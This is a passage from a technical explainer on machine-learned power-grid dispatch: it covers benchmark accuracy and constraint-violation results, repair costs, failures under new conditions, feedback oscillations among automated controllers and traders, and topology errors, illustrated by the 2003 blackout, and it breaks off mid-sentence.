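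A learned model can also supply only a starting point or a guess at which limits will bind, and a conventional solver then computes the answer. If the guess misses a limit, a loop adds it back and solves the problem again until the solution violates no limits. Falconer and Mones note that such hybrids can give an exact solution but save less time, and that a good starting point often helps less than expected.

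### ML-OPF-Bench

Until recently it was hard to compare these designs because each research team used its own networks, data and measures. Liu and colleagues tested thirteen methods under common conditions in October 2026, eleven of them on DC-OPF and twelve on AC-OPF. The networks are standard test cases:

| Network | Generators | Loads | Lines and transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 6 | 21 | 41 |
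| 118-bus | 54 | 99 | 186 |
| 300-bus | 69 | 191 | 411 |

For each network they tried 50,000 random load patterns, with a standard deviation of 12% around the normal loads, and kept only those the solver could solve. From these they drew 10,000 cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The thirteen methods fall into three groups. Linear regression, an ordinary neural network and a graph network learn from solved cases without penalties. Six methods build the limits into training: a fixed penalty, adjustable penalties, the KKT conditions, two versions that learn from cost and penalties, and reinforcement learning. The last four add a calculation after the prediction. Two are the projection and the full AC-OPF solve described above. The third corrects reactive power in AC-OPF, and the fourth predicts which limits bind and recovers a dispatch from them.

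The benchmark measures prediction error, cost gap, violations and time per case. Prediction error is the average absolute error in generator output, as a percentage of the average output. The cost gap is the average difference from the solver's cost. For violations, the benchmark takes the worst breach of each kind of limit in each case, averages it over the cases and adds up the averages for all kinds. This total mixes units, because line overloads are fractions of the line's rating and generator violations are in per unit. It is therefore more useful for ranking methods than as a physical quantity. The time per case includes any repair.

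The results for DC-OPF on the 300-bus network show how little the first two measures reveal about the third:

| Method | Prediction error | Cost gap | Total violation | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.413% | −0.003% | 0.490 | 0.13 ms |
| Neural network | 1.789% | −0.152% | 0.991 | 0.46 ms |
| Neural network with fixed penalty | 1.170% | 0.019% | 0.550 | 0.48 ms |
| Network trained on cost and penalties only | 4.586% | 0.264% | 0.018 | 0.38 ms |
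| Fixed penalty, then projection | 1.333% | 0.564% | 0.000 | 11.3 ms |

Linear regression matched the optimal cost almost perfectly but still broke limits. Most of its violation came from generators. On average, the generator furthest outside its range was 0.444 per unit, or about 44 MW, past its limit. The neural network was more accurate than linear regression but had twice the total violation. The least accurate method in the table had the smallest violation of any method without a repair step, because it was trained only to keep costs and violations low, not to copy the solver's dispatch.

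Liu and colleagues ranked the methods on all four measures together. Linear regression came first for DC-OPF, and the neural network came first for AC-OPF, closely followed by linear regression and the full AC-OPF repair. No method was best at everything. Some AC scores look better than they should because the benchmark counts only cases in which the power flow converged. On the 300-bus network, it converged in 37.8% of cases for the graph network and 3.3% for the method that predicts binding limits.

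### What repair costs

Projection brought DC violations down to numerical precision on all three networks, and it was much faster than solving the problem from scratch. The AC repair was a different matter:

| Network | DC projection | DC solver | AC repair | AC solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 1.0 ms | 15 ms | 233 ms | 67 ms |
| 118-bus | 4.5 ms | 420 ms | 564 ms | 433 ms |
| 300-bus | 11.3 ms | 3,326 ms | 1,553 ms | 14,093 ms |

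On the two smaller networks, predicting and then repairing a solution took longer than solving the problem with the reference solver. On the 300-bus network, it was about nine times faster. Liu and colleagues do not name the reference solver, and its DC times look slow. Piloto and colleagues solved DC-OPF on a 500-bus grid in about 1.3 seconds, less than half the time the benchmark reports for 300 buses. The speed advantages in the table may therefore be smaller against a faster solver.

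Every AC test case needed the repair, so none of the raw predictions passed the violation check. The repair left no measurable violation on the 30- and 118-bus networks. On the 300-bus network, the recovery solver failed in 108 of the 1,000 cases, and the program then returned the unrepaired dispatch. The average violation fell from 0.686 to 0.074, almost exactly 10.8% of the original figure, as expected if 892 dispatches had no violations and the other 108 were as bad as before. An operator using such a system would need a fallback for about one dispatch in nine.

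### Outside the training range

A model cannot learn a limit that never affected dispatch in its training data. Suppose engineers train one for the three-bus network only on demands below 270 MW. In every training case generator 1 supplies all the demand, and the model learns this rule perfectly. At a demand of 330 MW, it assigns all 330 MW to generator 1 instead of the correct 210 MW, which puts 220 MW on line 1–3 and exceeds the line's limit. Training accuracy does not reveal this error, because the line never reaches its limit in the training data.

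Liu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on the 118-bus network without retraining the models. The milder test roughly doubled the spread of the loads and left the limits unchanged. The neural network's error rose from 0.711% to 1.455% for DC-OPF and from 0.306% to 1.549% for AC-OPF. Across all methods and measures, results typically became two to three times worse.

The second test used a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid. The neural network's error rose from 0.711% to 78.0% for DC-OPF and from 0.306% to 87.1% for AC-OPF. In the DC case, the most overloaded line carried about two and a half times its rating on average. The predicted dispatches appeared to cost 29% less than the optimum in DC and 26% less in AC, for the same reason that the 246/54 dispatch looks cheap. The AC power flow did not converge for any of the graph network's dispatches. Models trained with penalties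 did about as badly as the plain neural network because their penalties were based on the old conditions.

This case changes the operating limits as well as the load, so it does not measure the effect of heavy demand alone. Most of the models take only the loads as input, so they could not account for the changed limits. In the three-bus network, such a model that has learned to predict 240 MW at a demand of 300 MW will still predict 240 MW if hot weather lowers the rating of line 1–3 to 170 MW, although the right answer is then 210 MW. The large errors are therefore at least as informative about using a model after its network data has changed as about unusual demand, and both occur on real grids.

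Only projection and the AC repair kept violations low in the congested case, and both used the new limits. Projection met every DC limit in about 7 milliseconds, at a cost 3.8% above the optimum. The AC repair matched the solver's dispatch in about 600 milliseconds. The feasibility came from the optimisation after the prediction, so these results are not evidence that the learned model worked under the new conditions.

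The benchmark did not test topology changes, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. Its optimisation problems also contain no contingencies, so a dispatch with zero violation may still lack N-1 security, as the 240/60 dispatch does. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that graph networks trained only on the complete grid produced larger violations when one element was missing, though their cost gaps remained comparable to the 3–4% typical of DC-OPF.

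### More data and larger models

More training data can make a model more accurate without removing its constraint violations. Liu and colleagues trained models for the 118-bus network on between 1,000 and 35,000 cases. Over that range, the neural network's AC prediction error fell by 83%, but its violation of reactive power limits fell by only 43%. In DC-OPF, its violation of generator limits was higher with 35,000 cases than with 1,000. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026), an earlier paper, reached the same conclusion about reactive power, but three of the same researchers wrote it, so it is not independent support.

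Larger networks did not reliably help either. In the AC tests, a network with four hidden layers of 128 units reached an error of 0.206%, while one with 512 units per layer reached 0.310% despite using nearly five times as much computation. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) similarly reports cost gaps as low as 0.03% with networks up to ten times smaller than those in earlier work. It is also easier to prove limits on the worst-case errors of small networks.

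An independent study, *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (Dada and Lawrence, 2025), had already questioned the value of complex models. It tested two neural networks that predict voltages against much simpler methods, on grids of 30 and 118 buses. Linear regression predicted voltages better than DeepOPF-V, an established neural network, on all three datasets. On one of them, DeepOPF-V did no better than always predicting each bus's average voltage, regardless of the loads. Dada and Lawrence suggest that the usual way of making data, by varying loads around a normal level, produces voltages that hardly change. High accuracy on such data may show mainly that the test was easy.

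Dada and Lawrence also built a more accurate network, OPFormer-V, based on the transformer design behind language models. On the 30-bus network, its average squared error in voltage angle was about 40 times smaller than DeepOPF-V's. But it broke limits on real generation almost as often (10.5% against 11.0%) and limits on reactive generation more often (16.6% against 14.9%). DeepOPF-V's average cost gap on that network was only −0.025% because positive and negative errors cancelled out. The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, was 2.4%. Dada and Lawrence left out an optional step that corrects some generator violations, which they say makes little difference.

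### Choice of measure and data format

Published violation figures are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Liu and colleagues record the worst violation in each case. *LUMINA* (2026), which presents a model and benchmark for AC-OPF, combines the violations at all buses and lines and divides by the square root of the number of buses. By this measure, a single imbalance of 20 MW, or 0.2 per unit, on a 10,000-bus grid scores only 0.002. Averages are useful for comparing models across grids of different sizes, but they can hide a single overloaded line, which can be enough to start an outage.

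A model can also change its answer when nothing about the grid has changed. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) tested 17 models and processing pipelines by changing how the same grid was described in thirteen equivalent ways, such as renumbering the buses, listing the equipment in another order or measuring angles from a different bus. Every one failed at least six of the thirteen tests, meaning that its predictions shifted by more than a very small threshold. Fifteen were untrained networks, which can reveal a flaw in a design but not how a trained model performs. The other two were trained models that their developers had released publicly.

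In GridSFM-Open, a learned dispatch model, reordering the rows of the data changed the cost of the predicted dispatch by a median of 23.4% of the optimal cost. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair traced the model's sensitivity largely to the code that prepares its inputs, including an indexing bug. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this sensitivity because they present each case in only one format.

The same researchers then trained four models on a 500-bus grid, with and without rewritten versions of the cases. Adding these versions made all four models more consistent overall and reduced the largest violations, but no prediction was feasible. The tolerance of one millionth of a per-unit value does not explain this result, although it is far stricter than an operator would need. Even for the best model, the largest imbalance at a single bus exceeded 30 per unit, or thousands of megawatts, in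 the worst 5% of cases. The models predicted voltages and generation directly, with no power flow or repair afterwards.

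## How learned dispatch can diverge

Dispatch repeats every few minutes, and each new dispatch starts from the grid state that the previous one left, so one error, such as an infeasible prediction, can lead to a larger one. Engineers call this divergence. They use the same word when a power flow calculation finds no solution, and when several controllers that are stable alone together cause growing swings in the grid. These three problems look different in a control room and need different responses.

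### A power flow with no solution

Most programs solve the AC power flow with Newton's method. They guess the voltage and angle at every bus, calculate how far power is from balancing at each one, adjust the guess to shrink the mismatch, and repeat. For an ordinary dispatch, a few rounds nearly eliminate the mismatch. For a bad one, the mismatch can grow or fluctuate until the program reaches its limit on rounds and stops.

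Sometimes the power flow equations have no solution for the predicted dispatch. If a line has reactance X and the voltage at both ends is V, the flow is V²/X times the sine of the angle between the ends. A sine never exceeds 1, so the line can carry at most V²/X. With V = 1 and X = 0.5 per unit, that is 2 per unit, or 200 MW in the standard test networks. A prediction that puts 220 MW on this line needs an angle with a sine of 1.1, which is impossible. DC-OPF does not detect the problem because it replaces the sine with the angle itself and returns 1.1 radians, or 63 degrees.

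In other cases a solution exists, but the first guess is too far away for the method to reach it. A failed calculation is a good reason to reject a dispatch, but it does not prove that the grid could not carry it.

The operator sees an error message instead of voltages and flows. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, most of the graph network's dispatches for the 300-bus network would have produced this result. When the error appears, nothing has changed on the grid yet, and the generators can stay at the last accepted dispatch. If software sent the new dispatch anyway and it had no solution, the grid would have no steady state to settle into. Voltages would sag or generators would fall out of step until relays disconnected equipment.

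### A control loop that overcorrects

Suppose generation is 100 MW short and a controller corrects the error step by step. At each step it removes a fraction k, called the gain, of the error as it stood d steps earlier:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k e(t − d).

Without delay, d is 0 and each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. A gain of 0.5 halves the error at each step. A gain of 1.5 turns the shortage of 100 MW into a surplus of 50 MW, then into a shortage of 25 MW, and the error still dies out. Above a gain of 2, each overshoot is larger than the error before it, so the error grows.

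Delay lowers this limit. With d = 1, look for errors that change by the same factor z at every step. The formula then becomes z² = z − k. For k above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth and the swings change by a factor of √k per step. They die out only if k is below 1. With a delay of two steps, the limit is about 0.62. In general, the loop is stable for positive gains up to

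k < 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)).

This matters for learned models because their main attraction is speed, and running a model more often helps only if each correction is smaller. If a correction takes five minutes to show up in the measurements, a program that runs every five minutes has a delay of one step, and a gain of 0.5 is safe. A faster model that runs every minute has a delay of five steps, which lowers the limit on the gain to about 0.28, so the same gain of 0.5 makes the swings grow.

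Besides correcting errors, real dispatch programs calculate outputs for a forecast demand and can allow for instructions they have already sent. The loop appears when a program reads measurements that do not yet reflect its last instruction and treats the remaining error as new. An engineer sets the gain of a conventional controller, but a neural network's gain, which is how strongly its output responds to a change in the input, varies with the operating point. In the three-bus network, generator 1's best response to extra demand changes direction at 270 MW. Retraining can also change the gain, and the Jiangsu team updated its agents twice a week.

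An operator would see regular swings in frequency, line flows or the area control error, each larger than the last. Each dispatch might still pass its power flow check. Holding the generators at their present outputs stops the swings from growing, which suggests that the dispatch feedback loop is the cause.

### Several controllers acting on the same error

Now suppose three controllers read the same error, each with a gain of 0.5. If all three act at once, their combined gain is 1.5. That is still stable without delay. With one step of delay it is above the limit of 1, and the swings grow by about 22% per step. The table gives the remaining error in megawatts, starting from a shortage of 100 MW, with surpluses shown as negative:

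| Step | One controller | Two controllers | Three controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 3 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 4 | −25 | −100 | −125 |
| 5 | −25 | 0 | 175 |
| 6 | −12.5 | 100 | 362.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 6.25 | 0 | −443.75 |

Three companies could each install a controller, test it alone and find it safe, yet the controllers together could produce the gain of 1.5 without anyone having chosen it. The operator would see the same growing swings as with a single bad loop, but each controller's log would show a reasonable response to the error. Switching off any one of the three would stop the growth, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that it was the faulty one. Reactive Technologies (2026), a company that sells grid measurements, warns in a slide presentation of a similar confusion, in which interaction between controllers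 can look like a swing that one machine is forcing on the grid.

### Prices and responsive demand

Customers who respond to prices can create such a loop without any controller reading the error directly. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses a market in which households and firms pay the wholesale price. The operator knows the generators' costs but not how much customers value electricity, so it has to predict demand, in the simplest case by assuming that the next interval will be like the last. It sets the price to the marginal cost of meeting that demand, customers adjust to the price, and their new consumption becomes the next prediction.

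A hypothetical market balances at 300 MW and $40 per megawatt-hour. Each extra dollar adds 10 MW of generation and cuts consumption by 5 MW. If a disturbance raises the price to $44, customers use 280 MW. The operator then plans for 280 MW, which lowers the price to $38. Customers respond by using 310 MW, and planning for that raises the price to $41. With each price change, the deviation from $40 halves and changes sign.

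Suppose automated devices make customers three times as responsive, so that each extra dollar cuts consumption by 15 MW. At $44 they use 240 MW, which lowers the next price to $34. At $34 they use 390 MW, which raises the price to $49. The price has now deviated from $40 by $4, $6 and $9, growing by half each time.

The stability condition compares customers' and generators' price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Roozbehani and colleagues divide the customers' elasticity by the generators', ignoring signs, and call the largest value of this ratio over all prices the maximal relative price elasticity. Prices settle if this value is below one. In the example, the ratio at the balance point is 0.5 for the first group of customers and 1.5 for the second. A ratio of r has the same effect as a gain of 1 + r in the control loop without delay.

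The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a market that violates it at some prices may still settle. The model also leaves out line losses, congestion and limits on generators, and Roozbehani and colleagues do not examine whether these would reduce or worsen the swings. They expect storage and automated demand response to make demand more elastic, which pushes a market towards the limit. A learned demand forecast could help if its training data showed how customers react to prices, but data from years before these technologies were common would not show their effect on that reaction.

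### Reserve swings in the Netherlands

The Dutch grid has already had swings of this kind. In Europe, companies that buy or sell electricity have to keep to a schedule, and they pay or receive an imbalance price for deviations. The Dutch and Belgian operators publish the imbalance and its price almost in real time, so that companies will deliberately deviate from their schedules when this helps the grid. This practice, called passive or smart balancing, can reduce how much reserve power the operator has to activate.

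In November 2024 the Dutch operator, TenneT, reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 GW in its activated reserves (Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*). TenneT attributed them to companies' large and very fast response to the published data and warned of a risk to the stability of the whole continental grid. According to a proposed change to the Dutch grid code, *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, the companies' equipment reacts faster than the reserves that TenneT activates, so the reserves cannot absorb the change, and a surplus quickly turns into a shortage and back.

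Lips and Lens say the companies' control methods are unknown, so the Dutch swings are evidence about fast responses to a shared signal, whether or not machine learning was involved. A learned controller that maximised its owner's revenue would receive the same signal and have the same incentive to respond.

TenneT enlarged its reserves, redesigned its automatic controller, limited how fast equipment may change its output, and increased the delay in its published data from two minutes to five. It lengthened the delay to make the result of responding less certain, which should lower the combined gain if fewer companies respond. This measure is questionable because the companies that still respond use older data, which lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable.

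### Simulated traders and batteries

To study the incentives, Lips and Lens modelled two companies as players in a game. A power station fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short. Each company can supply up to 150 MW. If only one responds, it earns a gain g. If both do, they turn the shortage into a surplus and each loses an amount l. Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and each responds with probability p. Responding and staying out are equally attractive when

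(1 − p) g = p l, so p = g / (g + l).

The probability that both respond is then p². For slow equipment acting ten minutes after the failure, p is 0.71, so the companies overshoot about half the time. Neither has made a mistake, since neither could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

The two companies also learned from repeated play in a simulation. When they kept some randomness in their choices, they overshot in 14% to 26% of rounds on average, depending on the scenario, and in more than half under some learning settings. Lips and Lens consider such randomness realistic for both people and machine learning. When each company always chose the option with the better record, the average fell below 1%, usually because one of the two learned to stay out. Overshoots were more common when companies acted later in the 15-minute settlement period, which is a further reason to doubt the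 longer data delay.

In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) estimated how much battery capacity the Belgian system could absorb. Using 2023 market data and a price signal two minutes old, they simulated batteries that charge or discharge at full power whenever the latest published price crosses a threshold. The batteries followed fixed rules and did not learn. With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. Costs rose beyond that point and exceeded the no-battery level from 450 MW, because the operator had to pay for reserves to correct the batteries' overshoots.

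The batteries still made money at 450 MW, so falling profits would not have made their owners stop in time. Imbalances measured every minute grew as more batteries joined, but the 15-minute averages used for billing hardly changed, because surpluses and shortages within each period cancelled out. An operator looking only at the averages would have missed the swings. The capacity thresholds are rough, because the simulation leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries and activates reserves every minute instead of every four seconds.

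Learning controllers are entering the imbalance market, at least in research. *Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one for batteries that respond to Belgian imbalance prices. The Belgian grid operator, Elia, plans to use simulated "self-learning bots" to test new price formulas, according to its *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025). Profit doesn't reliably show whether such programs help the system. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) cites a trading algorithm, tested on German data from 2017 to 2019, that would have made money without supporting the system.

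Learning can also reduce the swings. In *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026), simulated consumers with their own generation and storage learned from feedback about total demand. Average prices over the day ranged from 1.053 to 1.298 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.043 to 1.475 yuan when the consumers treated prices as fixed and ignored the future value of stored energy. The learning consumers trained on feedback that their own actions affected, whereas historical prices do not respond to the actions of a controller trained on them.

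### RAND's grid simulations

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at the US research organisation RAND examined what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. They adapted an existing game in which generators choose how much to produce and load aggregators choose how much power to take for their customers. Each player's payoff combines its own cost or benefit with a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and demand. In each round, the program picks one player at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that player off. The player is most likely to choose a high-payoff option but may choose any available one.

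The researchers gave AI users four advantages, one at a time: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer communication failures, and a stronger tendency to pick the best option. They varied the number of AI users from one to twelve of each kind and added cases with six users of only one kind. They ran each combination 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run, for a total of about 1,400 runs excluding the baselines.

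Only the wider choice of actions led to worse results. AI users could move to any output in their range, while the others could only move to levels near their current one. With few AI users, total welfare climbed towards its best value. With more of them, welfare climbed faster, but more runs then dropped to a much worse state. The number of AI users at which this begins is unclear, because the paper reports the same favourable result once with three AI users of each kind and once with six.

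A player with the full range of actions occasionally makes a very bad choice by chance. The next player may be unable to correct it, because that player is of the wrong kind or can move only a little. Players with a narrow range also sometimes choose badly, but their errors are small enough for others to correct. Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could lower performance if its range of actions is unconstrained, a significant share of operators use it, and clearly inefficient choices remain possible.

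The model represents AI as a wider range of options for players and contains no trained network, so the result is evidence about the range of options more than about AI. Every player in the original game had that wider range, and RAND's rerun of it also dropped to the worse state in many runs, although the original paper had not reported two separate outcomes. Tapia and colleagues say that they could not fully reproduce the original paper, that other algorithms might behave differently, and that their model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND's popular account describes thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The runs also end in a stable bad state, whereas an unstable loop would produce growing swings.

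### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to lower the gain. If each of the three controllers in the table used a gain of 1/6 instead of 1/2, their combined gain would be 0.5 and the error would die out. But if two of them were out of service, the third would correct the error slowly, leaving about 20 MW of the original 100 MW after eight steps. Choosing the gain also requires knowing how many controllers are active. In RAND's model, restricting AI users to small moves involved a similar trade-off. It eliminated the drops to the worst state, but welfare settled about sixty times as far below zero as in the best cases with a few unrestricted users. Limits on ramp rates also slow the swings, though Lips and Lens found that these limits slightly raised the chance of an overshoot.

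Damping reduces abrupt changes. In the example with the more responsive customers, suppose the operator sets each new price halfway between the old price and the newly calculated one. The deviation then shrinks to a quarter at each step instead of growing by half. But the price also differs from the true marginal cost for a few intervals, which gives customers a weaker reason to respond to a real shortage. The same trade-off between price formulas appeared in the Belgian simulation. A formula that averages the prices of activated reserves gave the lowest balancing costs with 300 MW or more of batteries, but the formulas with sharper prices did better at low capacities.

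Designers can also build damping into a learned controller. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) trains storage controllers with a score that falls with the square of the change between consecutive commands. Like the penalties for dispatch models, this discourages abrupt moves but doesn't rule them out. The grid also provides some damping. Reactive Technologies describes a region where the operator had to redispatch generators to keep enough of it. Customers pay for the costlier dispatch, as they do with N-1 security.

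When the Dutch grid operator has had to activate reserves in both directions within a settlement period, it switches to separate prices that penalise deviations either way. Doucet (2023) explains that this rule is meant to keep companies from reversing the imbalance. A company that helped reduce the imbalance early in the period can lose money because of what others did later, which makes helping less attractive. The 1 GW oscillations occurred while this rule was in force.

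Another option is to have the three controllers take turns, one per step, so that the loop behaves like the single controller in the table. Each controller then acts only a third as often, and if one fails, every third step goes without a correction. Simultaneous action can disturb a grid even without feedback. European frequency dipped by about 100 millihertz on 2 August 2025 and 117 millihertz on 1 December, beyond the normal range of 50 millihertz either way, according to the *35rd SO ESC Minutes*, from a committee of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The minutes link the most frequent dips, at around 22:00, to ramps that follow the market timetable, and describe the deviations as not critical. ENTSO-E's *Report on Deterministic Frequency* lists gradual ramping of schedules among the solutions. Gradual ramping spreads out the change, but plants then can't move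 straight to the output they have sold.

Controllers can also share information about what they are doing. If each of the three knew the total correction ordered in the previous step, it could subtract that from the old measurement to get the present error. The combined gain of 1.5 would then be safe despite the delay, and the errors would run 100, 100, −50, 25, −12.5. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) similarly concludes that large numbers of devices such as water heaters need some global information to avoid switching on together. Lips and Lens suggest a communication channel between companies so that they can alternate.

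A stricter version settles the plan before anyone acts. In *On the Smart Coordination of Flexibility Scheduling in Multi-carrier Integrated Energy Systems* (2025), a coordinator sends out prices, generators and customers reply with their planned output or consumption, and the coordinator revises the prices until the plans match. This takes several rounds of messages, which have to converge and may not fit into a five-minute cycle. Any shared signal also creates a possible common-cause failure, since a wrong value affects every controller at once.

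A national signal can cause problems on local lines even when it is correct, because it includes no information about them. Exploratory analysis in CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), a Dutch study of neighbourhood grids, found that many devices correcting the national imbalance at once could overload local networks in about 200 quarter-hours. The local network company could not predict these peaks, because the price signals arrive only shortly beforehand. CE Delft expects the problem to change as large batteries do more of the balancing. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) proposes prices that depend on local congestion. In their model, these prices reduced unexpected peaks in congested areas while companies elsewhere kept helping to balance the grid. The operator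 would need to know, shortly before each price goes out, which lines are congested.

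## Acting on outdated topology

Every dispatch program works from a record of which lines and transformers are in service. The record becomes outdated when a line opens or closes but either nobody reports the change or no program processes the report. A learned dispatch model can act on outdated topology in two ways, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the network record is correct but the model cannot use it. Most of the models in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues take only the loads as input, so training ties them to one network. When a line opens, operators may know within seconds, but the model keeps computing dispatches for the old network until engineers retrain it, which can take longer than the outage lasts.

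Other models, such as graph neural networks, take the topology as an input, but that input can be wrong. Retraining the model does not help, and a conventional solver given the same incorrect topology produces the same error.

### An open line recorded as closed

Suppose line 1–2 of the three-bus network has opened, but the record still shows it as closed. Demand is 300 MW. A program that considers only present limits still computes the 240/60 dispatch. The real network has no path through bus 2, so generator 1's whole output flows down line 1–3:

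| Line | Flow calculated from the record | Actual flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60 MW | 0 MW |
| 1–3 | 180 MW | 240 MW |
| 2–3 | 120 MW | 60 MW |

Line 1–3 can carry 180 MW, so it is overloaded by a third. The right dispatch for the real network is 180/120 MW. With a correct record, a solver would find this dispatch, and so would an accurate model that takes topology as an input. A model with the old network in its weights would predict 240/60 whether or not the record was correct. A power flow calculation that uses the same wrong record would show no overload at 240/60. Limits that engineers calculated for the old network could also be too loose for the new one.

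N-1 security usually keeps the first error of this kind from causing an overload. The secure 180/120 dispatch already allows for the loss of line 1–2, so line 1–3 stays within its limit even if nobody has noticed the outage.

A second failure is much more dangerous. Assume that lines 1–2 and 2–3 can carry any power diverted onto them when line 1–3 fails. With all lines in service, losing line 1–3 does no harm because generator 1's 180 MW flows through bus 2 instead. But if line 1–2 is already open, the same failure cuts off generator 1 and leaves 120 MW to meet a demand of 300 MW. Contingency analysis on the old record would still class the loss of line 1–3 as harmless. Operators who knew line 1–2 was open would try to close it again or start another generator near the load, but those relying on the old record would have no reason to act.

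### How breaker signals become a network model

In a substation, lines, transformers and generators connect to metal bars through circuit breakers. The topology processor starts from a detailed model of these parts, called a node-breaker model. It merges each set of points connected by closed breakers into a single bus, and it counts a line as in service if closed breakers connect both its ends to the rest of the network. This produces the much smaller bus-branch model that power flow and dispatch programs use.

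Opening one breaker can change the connections of more than one line. If the breaker joins two bars in a substation, opening it splits one bus into two, with some lines on each. A model with a fixed list of buses cannot represent the new bus.

Errors can enter at every step. A faulty contact can send the wrong breaker position, or a communication link can fail and leave the last value in place. A correct signal can arrive but not be matched to its line in the network model. A neighbouring company's lines are a particular problem, because their status has to pass between computer systems that may use different names for the same equipment. In 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, some companies updated a shared outage database immediately after a change and others only once a day, and no rule set a deadline for updates.

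### How a state estimator detects the error

The state estimator can detect many topology errors because the meters measure the real network. Suppose the three-bus network has six meters, one on each generator, one on the load and one on each line, and that line 1–2 is open while the generators produce 240 and 60 MW. The estimator finds the two voltage angles, measured relative to bus 3, that best fit all six readings on the recorded network. If the readings are weighted equally, the best fit matches the generation and load readings exactly but misses each of the three line readings by 60 MW.

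Engineers then test whether ordinary meter error could explain the misfit. If the meters have a standard deviation of 2 MW, each difference of 60 MW is 30 standard deviations, and the sum of squares is

3 × 30² = 2,700.

With the right topology, this sum would average about 4, the number of readings minus the number of unknown angles. A value of 2,700 shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify which breaker is responsible. The estimate is also misleading, because it puts 180 MW on line 1–3, where the meter reads 240 MW.

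Marking line 1–2 as open makes all six readings fit, but a real grid has thousands of breakers to try. Li's (2024) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness*, found that a few topology errors made a conventional least-squares estimator inaccurate over much of the network. Li's alternative adds an unknown current at each switch, which should be close to zero if the switch's recorded position is right. The method minimises absolute values instead of squares, which drives most of these currents to zero, so the few that remain point to the wrong records. The largest network Li tested it on had more than 24,000 nodes.

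Meter readings don't reveal every error in the network record. If each generator produces 150 MW, line 1–2 carries no power whether it is open or closed, so both versions of the network fit all the readings. The error does no harm until the dispatch changes. If a program then uses the old record and moves the generators to 240 and 60 MW, it overloads line 1–3. Missing meters can also hide an error. Without the three line readings, the generation and load readings fit the wrong network perfectly. Li also discusses wrong switch positions that the improved estimator has trouble identifying.

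Replacing the estimator with a neural network can weaken this protection. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) notes that conventional learned estimators typically need retraining after a topology change. The paper's own graph network stayed relatively accurate with one or two lines open on a 2,000-bus model of Texas. Its accuracy depended partly on how close the open line was to the measuring devices.

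### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout is the best-documented case of operators working from an outdated picture of the network, though it involved no machine learning. It affected an area with 61,800 MW of load, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The Task Force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy operated the grid. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was responsible for watching the wider region and warning utilities of danger.

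At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator returned a result that did not match the measurements. A line belonging to another utility, Cinergy, was out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status in the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he worked on the problem, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

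At 14:02, the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touched a tree, and its relays disconnected it. This line had no automatic link to MISO's estimator either, and its owner did not promptly post the outage in the shared database. At about 14:40, MISO staff discovered that the estimator was not running on schedule and restored the trigger, but the program could not reach a solution while Stuart–Atlanta was recorded as in service. An engineer identified the line as the likely cause at 15:09. A MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service, so he spent about 20 more minutes trying to solve the network with the line included. The operator then phoned PJM, the coordinator responsible for the line, and learned that it was out. MISO's contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41. Full automatic operation resumed by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

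The Task Force calculated that the loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The loss mattered because one wrong entry had disabled the program that could have warned of other failures.

FirstEnergy had a separate problem with its alarm software, which stalled while processing an event shortly after 14:14. The operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped. The server that ran the software failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, because the same fault affected both servers. Computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08 and saw all the expected processes running. The alarms still weren't working, but the staff did not ask the control room about them.

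Four 345 kV lines then failed in the space of an hour:

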